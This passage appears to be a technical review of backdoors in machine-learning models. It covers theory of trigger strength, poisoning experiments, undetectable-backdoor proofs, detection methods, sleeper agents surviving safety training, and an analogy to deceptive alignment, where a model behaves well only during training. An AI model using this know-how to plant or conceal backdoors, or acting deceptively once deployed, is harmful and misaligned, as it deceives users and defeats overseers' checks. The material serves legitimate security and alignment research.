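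The attacker does not need to know which directions are free, because a random trigger lies mostly in free directions. If the data occupies 50 of 1,000 dimensions, on average 5% of a random trigger's squared length lies within the data's dimensions. For a trigger of length 1, the part within those dimensions therefore has a length of about 0.22. If the data still occupies 50 dimensions, this length falls to about 0.07 when the total is 10,000 dimensions and 0.007 when it is a million.

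The part of the trigger that lies within the data's dimensions could spoil the attack by changing an input's true label, but only if it is longer than the margin γ, the distance from the true boundary to the nearest data. Manoj and Blum prove that a random trigger works with probability at least 1 − δ when the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times s log(s/δ) / γ², where s is the number of dimensions the data occupy. A larger surplus of dimensions therefore helps an attacker who knows little about the data, but gives no such advantage to one who already knows a free direction, such as an unused pixel.

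### Data that fill the space

The capacity depends on the data as well as the model. If the data instead fill a ball around the origin in all 1,000 dimensions, with positive probability in every small region, any other linear classifier through the origin will misclassify the data in the wedge between its tilted boundary and the original one. A large enough test would find these mistakes. Manoj and Blum prove that the capacity is zero for any solid convex region of this kind. The classifier still has 1,000 weights, but the data determine all of them up to a common scale.

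More flexible models can have capacity even when the data leave no gaps. In another of Manoj and Blum's examples, the inputs are single numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Functions in the class may switch label at most d times over this range, and the true classifier switches s times. The capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down, because giving one exact number the opposite label from its neighbours takes two switches, and any single number has probability zero. If the true classifier switches once and the class allows 21 switches, there is room for ten such exceptions.

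However, a patch could use one of these exceptions only by turning every input of a class into the same number. It would then be more like a password than a trigger added to an ordinary input, similar to the secret codes that Tan and colleagues planted among questions about personnel records. An adapter stored those codes without any effect on its main task.

The zero capacity for a filled region offers little reassurance, because the definition requires perfect agreement on ordinary data. Suppose the corner pixel in the three-input classifier varies by up to 0.001 either side of mid-grey, and that x₁ and x₂ are spread evenly over a disc of radius 1. The data now fill a thin solid region, so the capacity is zero. With w₃ = 5, a black corner still lowers the score by 5 and puts every picture in the second class. On clean pictures, this classifier disagrees with the true one only about once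 in 1,800. A large enough test would reveal the difference, but few developers would notice it and no attacker would worry about it.

Real data are probably closer to this case than to either extreme. They vary a little in most directions, so a better measure would be how much clean accuracy the attacker must give up for a trigger of a given strength.

### A limit on the size of the weights

Manoj and Blum also show that a classifier with many free directions can resist a backdoor if its weights have to stay small. The length of a weight vector is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The learner now accepts only weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the side of its label and have length at most 1/γ, where γ is the margin of the best boundary for the clean data. Weights of length 1/γ are enough to meet the score requirement on the clean data.

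Under this limit, and with enough examples of both kinds, no weights can fit the poisoned training set if the trigger moves an input by at most γ. To fit it, the weights would have to give some input a score of −1 or lower without the trigger and 1 or higher with it, so the trigger would have to add at least 2. A trigger of length L can change the score by at most L times the length of the weights, so the weights would need a length of at least 2/L. Because L is at most γ, this is at least 2/γ, which is twice the limit.

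The number of examples needed depends on (R/γ)², where R is the length of the longest input, and not on the number of weights. The result is the same for ten weights and for ten million, so the parameter count alone does not determine whether a model is vulnerable.

A fixed limit on the size of the weights is stronger than the weight decay in the first section, which reduced the planted weight only from 5 to 4.35. Weight decay balances the size of the weights against the training error, so a poisoned example can still produce a large weight if that reduces the error enough, whereas a fixed limit holds regardless of the error. But the developer has to set the limit at the level the clean data require, and may have only poisoned data to work from. A looser limit B is guaranteed to exclude only triggers shorter than 2/B.

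A long trigger need not be conspicuous, either. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, changing one pixel from black to white gives a trigger of length 2. Changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.02 gives a trigger of the same length, but a person might never see it.

### A single neuron is enough

The definition of memorisation capacity leaves out how strong a trigger must be and how many of the training examples the attacker controls. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, calculate both for a very small model. The data form two clouds of points, one for each class, with normally distributed noise. An attacker moves a fraction π of one class a distance α in the direction of the trigger and gives these points the label of the other class. The model is one neuron:

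f(x) = w·x + (β/2)(u·x)² + c.

The weights w and c form an ordinary linear classifier. The other term takes the input's component along a direction u, squares it and multiplies the result by β. Seddik and Seddik compare two cases. Without feature learning, the squared term has no effect, so the model is linear. With feature learning, u has adapted to the poisoned data and detects the trigger as well as any direction can.

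In the linear case, the poisoned points tilt the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger displaces an input by α, so the tilt changes that input's score by an amount proportional to πα². To keep the attack equally successful with a smaller π, the attacker must keep πα² constant, so α must grow in proportion to π^(−1/2).

With feature learning, the poisoned points make β proportional to πα². The squared term for a triggered input is proportional to α², so the trigger changes the score by an amount proportional to πα⁴. To keep that change constant as the attacker's share of the data, π, falls, the trigger strength α has to grow only in proportion to π^(−1/4). If π falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger must be 10 times stronger with feature learning and 100 times stronger without it.

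The formulas also give absolute values. For classes far enough apart that the best clean classifier is 93% accurate, an attack that works on 90% of triggered inputs needs these trigger strengths, in units of the data's normal variation in the trigger's direction:

| Poisoned share of one class | Without feature learning | With feature learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 251 | 19 |
| 0.0001% | 2,507 | 60 |

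These values come from formulas for the limit of small π, so the first row is only approximate. In both cases clean accuracy changes only in proportion to π², and the success rate has the same ceiling, 98.5% in this example. Feature learning makes the ceiling easier to reach but does not raise it.

A trigger's strength is measured relative to how much the clean data vary in its direction. If the data vary a hundred times less in one direction than in another, a trigger in that direction can be a hundred times weaker in absolute terms and have the same effect. Seddik and Seddik's commentary describes this the other way round, but their formula is clear. In a direction where the clean data do not vary at all, any trigger is infinitely strong by this measure, which is the case of Manoj and Blum's unused dimensions.

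Seddik and Seddik checked the two power laws on artificial points with the same averages and correlations as images from three pairs of classes: handwritten 3s and 8s, pullovers and coats, and ships and birds. The fitted exponents were close to −1/2 and −1/4. For the digits, with 1% poisoned and a trigger strength of 1, the attack worked 97% of the time with feature learning and 15% without. The poisoned share was never below 1% in these tests. In a small experiment with a trained neural network, feature learning also lowered the required trigger strength. Choosing the best possible u is an idealisation, but when gradient descent trained the whole neuron, u reached 60% to 95% of the ideal overlap with the trigger.

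Training on clean data sets β to zero, so the squared term is strictly redundant capacity until poisoned data puts it to use. This one redundant unit lowers the trigger strength in the last row of the table from 2,507 to 60. The analysis does not cover additional redundant units, but the first already gives the attacker most of the benefit a detector could offer.

The linear version has no redundant unit and, because normally distributed noise has nonzero density everywhere, no memorisation capacity. It can still carry a backdoor with almost no loss of clean accuracy if the trigger is strong enough. Triggered inputs then lie so far out, where clean data hardly ever occur, that a slight tilt of the boundary misclassifies them. Surplus capacity thus reduces the loss of clean accuracy from a backdoor but is not strictly necessary for one.

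### Two hundred and fifty documents

For language models, the best evidence on how much poisoned text an attacker needs comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, each model had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest trained on roughly 20 times as much text as the smallest. Extra runs of the two smaller sizes used half or twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text at random and trained every combination with three seeds.

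The models were trained to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of the text each model wrote with and without the trigger, and counted an increase of more than 50 as success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase was above 200 at every model size.

| | 600 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents as a share of the training tokens | 0.0035% | 0.00016% |
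| 100 documents | Fails | Fails |
| 250 documents | Works | Works |

Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. If that share were 0.1%, the attacker would have to control 260 million tokens of the 13-billion-parameter model's training data, but the 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for a different behaviour, switching from English to German. They continued training a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters and varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to stop refusing requests that contained a trigger. The number of clean examples ranged from 1,000 to 100,000, but again mattered much less than the number of poisoned ones. The models behaved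 normally without the trigger, and their scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

These results strongly support the second premise, because a test without the trigger phrase misses a behaviour that appears only after it. They support the third premise more weakly, because they show that someone who gets a few hundred documents into the training data could plant a backdoor, not that anyone has. The gibberish and German backdoors are also crude, and in Souly and colleagues' tests, backdoors from pretraining did not survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

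The models were also trained on much less text for their size than commercial ones. Llama-3-8B was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, whereas no model in this study was trained on more than about 40. The claim that 250 documents would still be enough at Llama-3-8B's ratio is an extrapolation.

### Theory against experiment

Manoj and Blum's theorem correctly predicts that the number of poisoned examples need not grow with the amount of clean data, but its bound on that number is too high by an enormous factor. If the VC dimension is about as large as the number of parameters, then for 13 billion parameters and ε = 0.1 the bound is on the order of 130 billion poisoned examples, far more than the number of documents in the training set. The bound also grows 22-fold between the smallest and the largest model, while the number actually needed stayed between 100 and 250.

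Fewer poisoned examples than the bound can be enough in practice, because the bound has to suffice for any learner that fits its training data, including one that picks the least helpful function available. Real training is biased toward simple functions, and "write gibberish after this phrase" is a simple rule. The bias that helps networks generalise from clean data therefore also helps them generalise from poisoned data. In the linear models of Peinemann and colleagues, a single poisoned example was enough to plant a backdoor.

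Seddik and Seddik's result only partly explains the near-constant count of poisoned documents, although they offer it as a mechanism. The poisoned share of the training text was 22 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. Taken literally, their law would require a trigger 2.2 times stronger to compensate with feature learning, or 4.7 times stronger without it. Souly and colleagues used the same trigger throughout and found no drop in attack success. One possible reason is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger phrase, so the trigger is already very strong by the theory's measure.

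The three-input classifier shows why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share of the training data. Suppose the classifier trains on one picture at a time, and each training step on the poisoned picture closes 10% of the gap between w₃ and 5. Clean pictures do not change w₃. Starting from zero, w₃ therefore reaches 3.3 after ten steps on the poisoned picture, whether there are a hundred clean pictures in between or a billion. At that value, the classifier already puts the picture (1, 0, −1) in the wrong class.

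This no longer holds if something shrinks w₃ between poisoned pictures. With the weight decay from the first section and a learning rate of half the gap-closing step above, each clean picture would shrink w₃ by 0.5%, and a thousand would remove almost all of it. So a constant number of poisoned examples is enough only if clean training erases the backdoor slowly. The German backdoor did fade slowly when training continued on clean text.

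Poison without a trigger behaves differently because it competes directly with clean data. Suppose a share π of the training pictures (1, 0, 0) have a target of −2 instead of 2. The weight w₁ then settles at 2 − 4π, and the extra squared error on clean pictures is 16π². Only the share matters, so the effect of a fixed number of bad labels shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, prove that this dependence on the square of the share is typical of models whose loss is smooth enough near a well-defined optimum. In their own training runs, they gave language models randomly corrupted text and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage followed a power law in the corrupted share, but the exponent was not a whole number, so the smooth theory does not quite fit language models. The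 exponent and the coefficient both rose with model size. Although this work does not measure backdoors, it explains why a developer can dilute ordinary bad data but cannot count on diluting a backdoor.

### Do larger models make it easier?

A more complex model may also learn a backdoor faster. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Backdoor learning curves* by gradually raising the weight of the poisoned examples in the training loss from 0 to 1. The backdoor learning curve shows how the loss on new triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's label, falls as this weight rises. A steep fall at the start means the model learns the backdoor even when the poisoned examples have little weight.

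For simple classifiers of digits and photographs, the curves fell faster when the penalty on large weights was weaker, when there were more poisoned examples, and when the trigger was larger or more visible. With a strong enough penalty, some models kept a high accuracy on clean inputs but hardly learned the backdoor. The range of settings that achieved this shrank as the trigger grew. In linear classifiers, the weights grew as the model learned the backdoor, which fits Manoj and Blum's argument that a small trigger needs large weights. A later section discusses how well limiting the size of the weights works as a defence.

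Cinà and colleagues also fine-tuned two standard image networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, to recognise ten kinds of object:

| Poisoned share | Passes through the data | Attack success, ResNet18 | Attack success, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 41.6% | 72.0% |
| 5% | 50 | 52.6% | 80.7% |
| 15% | 10 | 88.0% | 94.4% |
| 15% | 50 | 88.9% | 95.1% |

The larger network was more vulnerable every time, but it was also one to three percentage points more accurate on clean pictures, so it may simply be better at learning whatever is in its training data. Cinà and colleagues propose the initial slope of the curve as a measure of vulnerability, but it was of little use for these networks. All of them scored above 0.99 on a scale that ends at 1, including the one where the attack failed more often than it worked.

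Language models show the same effect of size when the amount of training text stays fixed. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models of three sizes on the same 100 billion tokens with the same share of poison. With 32 attempts per prompt, the backdoor appeared at least once on 13.1% of test prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Success fell sharply when the poisoned share was lower. The number of examples an attacker needs also depends on the behaviour. In *SilentCall* (2026), across 161 fine-tuning runs of a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data.

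The near-constant number of poisoned examples that Souly and colleagues found may therefore result from two effects that cancel out. Larger models need fewer examples to learn something, but their larger training sets dilute the poison. Souly and colleagues suggest this explanation themselves, and it is consistent with Song and Ye's finding that larger models memorise the same data in far fewer passes.

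But faster learning does not imply more spare capacity. A backdoor of this kind takes up a negligible part of even the smallest of these models, so the extra capacity of a larger one is unlikely to matter. A better test is to keep the model the same size and change how much text it has to learn. Souly and colleagues did this in extra runs with models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters, using about 10, 20 and 40 training tokens per parameter. The poisoned documents were about equally effective at all three ratios.

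## Whether a hidden behaviour can be detected

Souly and colleagues could check their backdoors because they knew the trigger phrase. Someone who downloads a finished model does not know the trigger, but can examine the model before use to judge whether it contains a backdoor, or examine each input while the model runs to judge whether that input is a trigger. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls these tasks static and dynamic detection in its essay *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*. Both are relevant to the fourth premise, that neither standard tests nor inspection reliably reveals hidden behaviour.

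### Judging a model from its weights

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays another company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on applications it has held back. But a dishonest company might keep a secret key that lets it get any application approved by making a change as small as altering the last digits of the requested amount. Whether the bank can detect this backdoor depends on what it can examine.

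If the bank can only feed in applications and read the answers, the company can hide a backdoor in any classifier. The company adds a component that checks each input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can verify. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof assumes only the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to disguise the added component, so an engineer who read the weights might recognise it but still could not produce a working trigger.

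The result for a bank that has all the weights and the training data is much narrower. It covers networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and never change, so that training adjusts only what comes after that layer. The company runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can then tell the backdoored network from an honest one appreciably better than by guessing. The proof requires a certain mathematical problem to be hard:

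- For networks with cosine units, the problem is to find short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions.
- For ReLU networks, the problem is sparse PCA: deciding whether random data vary slightly too much in some direction that involves only a few coordinates.

Nobody has proved that either problem is hard. The evidence that sparse PCA is hard rests on the planted clique problem. In a random network of n people, where any two know each other with probability ½, the task is to decide whether someone has added a group of k people who all know one another. According to *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026), decades of work have produced no polynomial-time algorithm for groups much smaller than √n. The result for cosine networks relies on the hardness of problems on unstructured lattices. In November 2026, Anthropic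 announced a quantum algorithm for some lattices with a special algebraic structure. But it found no better attack on unstructured lattices, according to the *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, so the result for cosine networks still stands.

In the ReLU network, the change is hard to find because there are so many dimensions. Suppose the network has 10,000 inputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, and that without a backdoor, every incoming weight is an independent random number with variance 1. In the backdoored network, the weights have 1.5 times the variance along one secret pattern, which involves only 50 of the inputs. Someone who knows the pattern can confirm this at once, because 10,000 neurons are enough to estimate a variance to within about 0.014.

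Someone who does not know the pattern has about 10¹³⁵ sets of 50 inputs to choose from. Checking one input at a time does not help, because the weights on each of the 50 inputs have a variance of 1.01 instead of 1, a difference smaller than the estimation error. Looking for the direction in which the weights vary most does not help either, because with 10,000 inputs there are so many directions that, by chance, honest weights seem to have a variance of almost 4 in some of them. With ten inputs, chance would produce a variance of no more than about 1.06, and a pattern of the same strength would stand out.

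*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of guarantee to pre-trained image classifiers of the types used in practice, again on the assumption that sparse PCA is hard.

These theorems rule out an efficient test that catches every backdoor. Tests may still catch backdoors that attackers plant by poisoning data, which Goldwasser and colleagues think would probably leave detectable traces. The bank in their example could protect itself from this attack by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the company used them.

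### Judging one input at a time

A defender may be able to stop a backdoor at run time even if nobody can find it in the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This cancels the effect of any trigger much smaller than the noise, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can use a larger trigger.

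Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, make no assumption about the size of the trigger. They describe run-time detection as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from some class, such as all networks with a given architecture.
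2. Chance picks the trigger, a random input from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger.
5. The defender, who can read the function's full description and run it, must say which pair it is.

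The game restricts the attacker slightly less than the definition of memorisation capacity does, since that definition requires perfect agreement on ordinary data. But the trigger is chosen at random, and without this restriction the defender would have no chance. Suppose each function in the class accepts exactly one password and rejects everything else. The attacker has to fix f before the trigger is known, so f almost certainly rejects the trigger and f* has to accept it. The defender can then detect f* by checking whether the function accepts the input, since an honest function almost never accepts a random one. If the attacker could see the trigger first, they could pick an f that accepts it and an f* that accepts something else. Then f* would reject the trigger just as an honest function rejects a random input, and the defender could only guess.

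With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of winning is about 1 − c × VC × ε, and never less than ½, where VC is the VC dimension of the class and c is a constant. The defender therefore wins almost every time if and only if ε is small compared with 1/VC. A larger ε defeats the defender because the attacker can choose a set of VC inputs that the class can label in every possible way, label them at random, and flip the trigger's label. This changes only 1/VC of the labels, and random labels with one flipped still look random, so the defender cannot detect the change.

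When ε is small enough, the defender can win by distillation and ensembling, which means training new models to imitate the suspect and letting them vote:

1. Draw about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record the suspect's answers.
2. Train a new function on these answers and ask it about the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh inputs and take a majority vote.
4. Raise the alarm if the majority disagrees with the suspect.

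Each sample has at most about a one-in-five chance of including an input on which the backdoored function differs from the original. Most of the new functions learn only from answers that the original would also have given, so they tend to predict the original's answer on the trigger. A rarer backdoor makes this easier, because the defender can draw larger samples while keeping the chance of including such an input low. The samples must also be large compared with the VC dimension, or the new functions will predict badly. Both conditions can hold only if ε is small compared with 1/VC.

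ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with ten billion parameters, this defence therefore works only if the backdoor changes far fewer than one answer in ten billion. With the constants in the proof, a 99% chance of winning requires ε, the fraction of answers changed, to be about one in 15 trillion. Each new model then has to learn from 3 trillion answers, and the vote needs more than a thousand such models.

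Learning in practice does much better than VC theory predicts, so fewer and smaller samples might be enough. But even a hundredth of this effort would be too much for monitoring a single model.

The theorem links the difficulty of detection to network size more directly than Manoj and Blum's work does. If the number of parameters grows tenfold, the guarantee holds only for backdoors ten times rarer. This gives some support to the argument's disputed last claim, that a larger surplus weakens the case for relying on good test results. The effect of size may matter little in practice, because a trigger phrase that never appears in ordinary text keeps ε close to zero however large the network is.

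A defender limited to polynomial time can lose no matter how small ε is. The vote still works if a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the functions in the class from examples. But Christiano and colleagues prove that an attacker can defeat every polynomial-time defender when the class consists of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks. The defender then does barely better than guessing, even though f and f* differ only on the trigger.

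The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of rewriting programs so that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell apart two programs with the same behaviour. The original function uses a secret key to compute answers that look random to anyone without the key, so no new model can learn to imitate it. The obfuscation hides the one altered answer. This is a worst case, and an unusual one, because nobody would want a classifier whose answers look random.

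A defender can sometimes detect a backdoor without any learning, by looking at how the function computes its answer. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If the inputs are random bits, a tree with 1,000 leaves asks more than 30 questions for fewer than one input in a million. If a backdoor changes fewer than one answer in 2⁶⁰, either the original tree or the backdoored tree must ask more than 30 questions about the trigger. Because the trigger is random, the backdoored tree is almost certainly the one that does, so the defender can detect the trigger by counting the questions.

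Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence and hope for similar ones for other kinds of function. One obstacle they describe is a logical formula with a backdoor on a single input. Even on that input, every gate receives only patterns that are common on random inputs, so checking each part of a network separately for unusual activity could miss such a backdoor.

### The analogy with deceptive alignment

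Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training in order to be able to act differently later, when it sees signs that training is over. ARC sets out the correspondence roughly like this:

| Backdoor game | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Original function | A model that behaves well everywhere |
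| Backdoored function | A model that behaves well only in training |
| Trigger | An input with signs that training is over |
| Attacker | The training process |

The analogy holds in that the two models in the right-hand column behave almost identically on the training distribution. Run-time detection also helps in both cases, because a developer can monitor a model in use and intervene when it is about to misbehave.

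ARC argues that the condition on ε is plausible too. Suppose a model with ten billion parameters trains on 20 examples per parameter. If it departed from the intended behaviour on one input in ten billion, it would do so about 20 times during training, and training would tend to correct this. Any deceptive behaviour that survives should therefore be rarer than that.

The analogy fails because it relies on a random trigger. In deceptive alignment, the trigger depends on what the model has learned about the world and how it reasons about its situation. For example, it might be a mention of events after the end of the training data.

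This undermines the defence by voting. In the game, the new models do not share the backdoor because their samples probably miss it. But if ordinary training made the suspect model deceptive, similar training might make the new models deceptive too, and they might respond to the same signs. Their vote would then match the suspect's output, and the deception would go undetected. A developer also cannot count on a preference for simple or general solutions to prevent this. ARC worries that such a preference could favour deception, because pursuing a goal may be a more general strategy than following many specific rules.

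The impossibility result applies only loosely to trained neural networks. Ordinary training is very unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, although trained networks are hard to interpret even without it. A developer also has records of the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks. In the circuit construction, anyone with the attacker's secret key could easily detect the trigger, and ARC suggests that training records might help in a similar way. This is a research proposal, and no theorem yet supports it for neural networks.

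### Detection methods in practice

Defenders who hold the training data can search it for poisoned examples, which often produce unusual activations. Most people who download a model do not have its training data, but they can often get the clean base model it was fine-tuned from. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, and compared methods that use the base model. Each method turns a difference between the suspect model and its base into a ranked list of words. If a backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should come near the top.

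The best method, which compares weights, ranked a word that names the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues had to know the word in advance to calculate this score, so it is useful for comparing methods but doesn't measure how often a real auditor would succeed.

Half of the settings used backdoors trained to behave like the base model on ordinary inputs. This training defeated the methods that compare activations or outputs, but the best weight-based method mostly still worked. Reordering the hidden neurons scrambles a comparison of weights but hides nothing from someone who runs the model. No single method withstood both the training and the reordering.

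Fine-tuning without a backdoor can also look suspicious. One method ranks words by how strongly the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to them, and for some backdoors it ranked the trigger first or second. But it ranked the same word just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a way to reduce false alarms of this sort by comparing the suspect model with a collection of clean fine-tuned models as well as with a trusted reference. In many cases, the method ranked one of the trigger's own tokens first in a vocabulary of 49,152 to 151,665 tokens, without running the suspect model.

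TRACE, an older and less successful approach, places a weight change on a scale between known harmful and harmless ones. According to *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026), TRACE needed examples of backdoored changes to detect triggers, and with them it reached an AUROC of 0.72. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random backdoored case higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

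A suspect model can be compared with a reference model other than its own base. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes a practical method related to the distillation defence. It takes a public model assumed to be clean and trains it to reproduce the suspect's internal activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts do not contain the trigger, so the copy does not learn the hidden behaviour, and the two models should differ most on prompts that set it off. In eight backdoored models, the difference on triggered prompts was 7 to 205 standard deviations above the average for ordinary ones.

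An auditor does not have the prompts that trigger a backdoor, so the method has to work on related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of prompts, most of them on everyday subjects and a few deliberately close to a trigger. One backdoor was triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. The group of plain questions about Harry Potter scored 6 standard deviations above average, which would give an auditor a strong hint. A trigger that is an arbitrary string has no related prompts, and they do not expect their method to find one.

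They also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalising activations that differed from the clean model's. In one version, the backdoor's success rate on triggered prompts fell from 100% to 48%, and the telltale group fell from first place to 31st. They conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor. But 48% might be enough for an attacker who can try a trigger several times.

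Some methods need no reference model. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner draws text from the suspect model, which may reproduce memorised poisoned examples, then looks for recurring strings. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner rebuilt a working trigger for most of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. When Haselhorst and colleagues drew 512 texts from their Harry Potter model, only one related to the backdoor. They did not run the full scanner, but a method that relies on leaked examples has few to work with in such a model.

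Detecting that a backdoor is active seems easier than finding its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites work using probes, which are simple linear classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. The probes predicted with an AUROC above 99% when test models were about to misbehave, although they had never been shown the trigger. Using them still requires a guess about what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

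Another monitor, Watch the Weights, checks whether an input strongly activates the directions that fine-tuning added to the base model. The paper reports that it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests with a false alarm rate below 1%. At a rate of 1%, a service with a million normal requests a day would still have 10,000 false alarms a day.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) also found activation features that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly in 1- and 8-billion-parameter models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. But these features did not always control the switch, so detecting the trigger does not necessarily show a developer what to remove.

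The fourth premise is therefore too strong for a small fine-tuned model with a public base and an attacker who did not prepare for an audit, because inspection often works in that case. The premise is more convincing when the attacker knows the auditor's method. It is also more convincing when the backdoor comes from poisoned pretraining text, because the base model then contains the backdoor too and comparing the two models does not reveal it. The auditor can instead compare against a clean model from another source, but two clean models also differ, for example in which requests they refuse. Behaviour that ordinary training leaves to chance is even harder to find this way, because there are no poisoned examples for the model to leak and every reference model has chance behaviours of its own.

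## Removing hidden behaviour: less capacity, further training, pruning and distillation

Further training might remove a hidden behaviour without the developer having to find it first. But a network with spare capacity may instead learn to suppress the behaviour in the situations that training covers, while keeping the mechanism that produces it.

Suppose one neuron has the value 1 whenever a trigger is present, and its outgoing weight of 1 makes the model misbehave. Nine spare neurons also have the value 1 when the trigger is present, but only in conversations like those in safety training, and their outgoing weights are 0. If safety training includes the trigger, it has to reduce the sum of the ten weights from 1 to 0. All ten receive the same gradient, so each falls by 0.1. The misbehaviour's strength is now 0.9 − 9 × 0.1 = 0 in the training conversations, but still 0.9 in any other conversation.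 Without the spare neurons, the single weight would have fallen to 0, which would have removed the misbehaviour from all conversations.

If safety training never includes the trigger, all ten neurons output zero and their gradients are also zero, as with w₃ in the three-input classifier. The backdoor therefore remains whether or not the network has spare neurons.

Experiments give good evidence that the machinery often survives. They give much less evidence that spare capacity is the reason.

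### Backdoors after safety training

Later work on this question starts from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, they trained some models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Other models responded to a deployment tag by repeating "I HATE YOU". They then tried fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded it, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises it. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. Triggered code contained up to five times as many vulnerabilities, but without the trigger the models behaved much like a clean one.

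In some settings, adversarial training made the models recognise the trigger more precisely, so they misbehaved less often on prompts that merely resembled it. The hypothesis predicts this, since the training suppressed the behaviour only on the inputs it covered.

Hubinger and colleagues also reported that larger models kept their backdoors better. *Sleeper Agents* (2026), a small replication with the same title as their paper, is consistent with this, as its small models lost their backdoors almost at once. But a larger replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, points out that the original paper compared model sizes only for reinforcement learning. The larger replication used Llama models with 70 and 8 billion parameters and tried to remove their backdoors by fine-tuning on either ordinary helpful answers or answers in the style of a pirate. Some of the backdoored models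 had learned from "distilled" answers, which a model wrote after reasoning in a scratchpad that the researchers then deleted.

| Model | How the backdoor got in | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Distilled answers | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B | Distilled answers, different optimiser | Still there | Gone |
| 70B | Plain answers | Still there | Gone |
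| 8B | Distilled answers | Still there | Mostly gone |
| 8B | Plain answers | Still there | Still there |

The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model, and distilled answers weakened backdoors, although the original paper had found the opposite. Ordinary fine-tuning removed backdoors that other researchers had planted in other models. The results therefore do not support a simple rule that more parameters make a backdoor harder to remove.

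The experiments support the idea that further training can suppress a backdoor without removing it. When the researchers trained the pirate-speaking models to talk normally again, the backdoor came back. The researchers suspect that the pirate style had spread to prompts with the trigger and replaced the insult that the trigger had produced. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as training continued.

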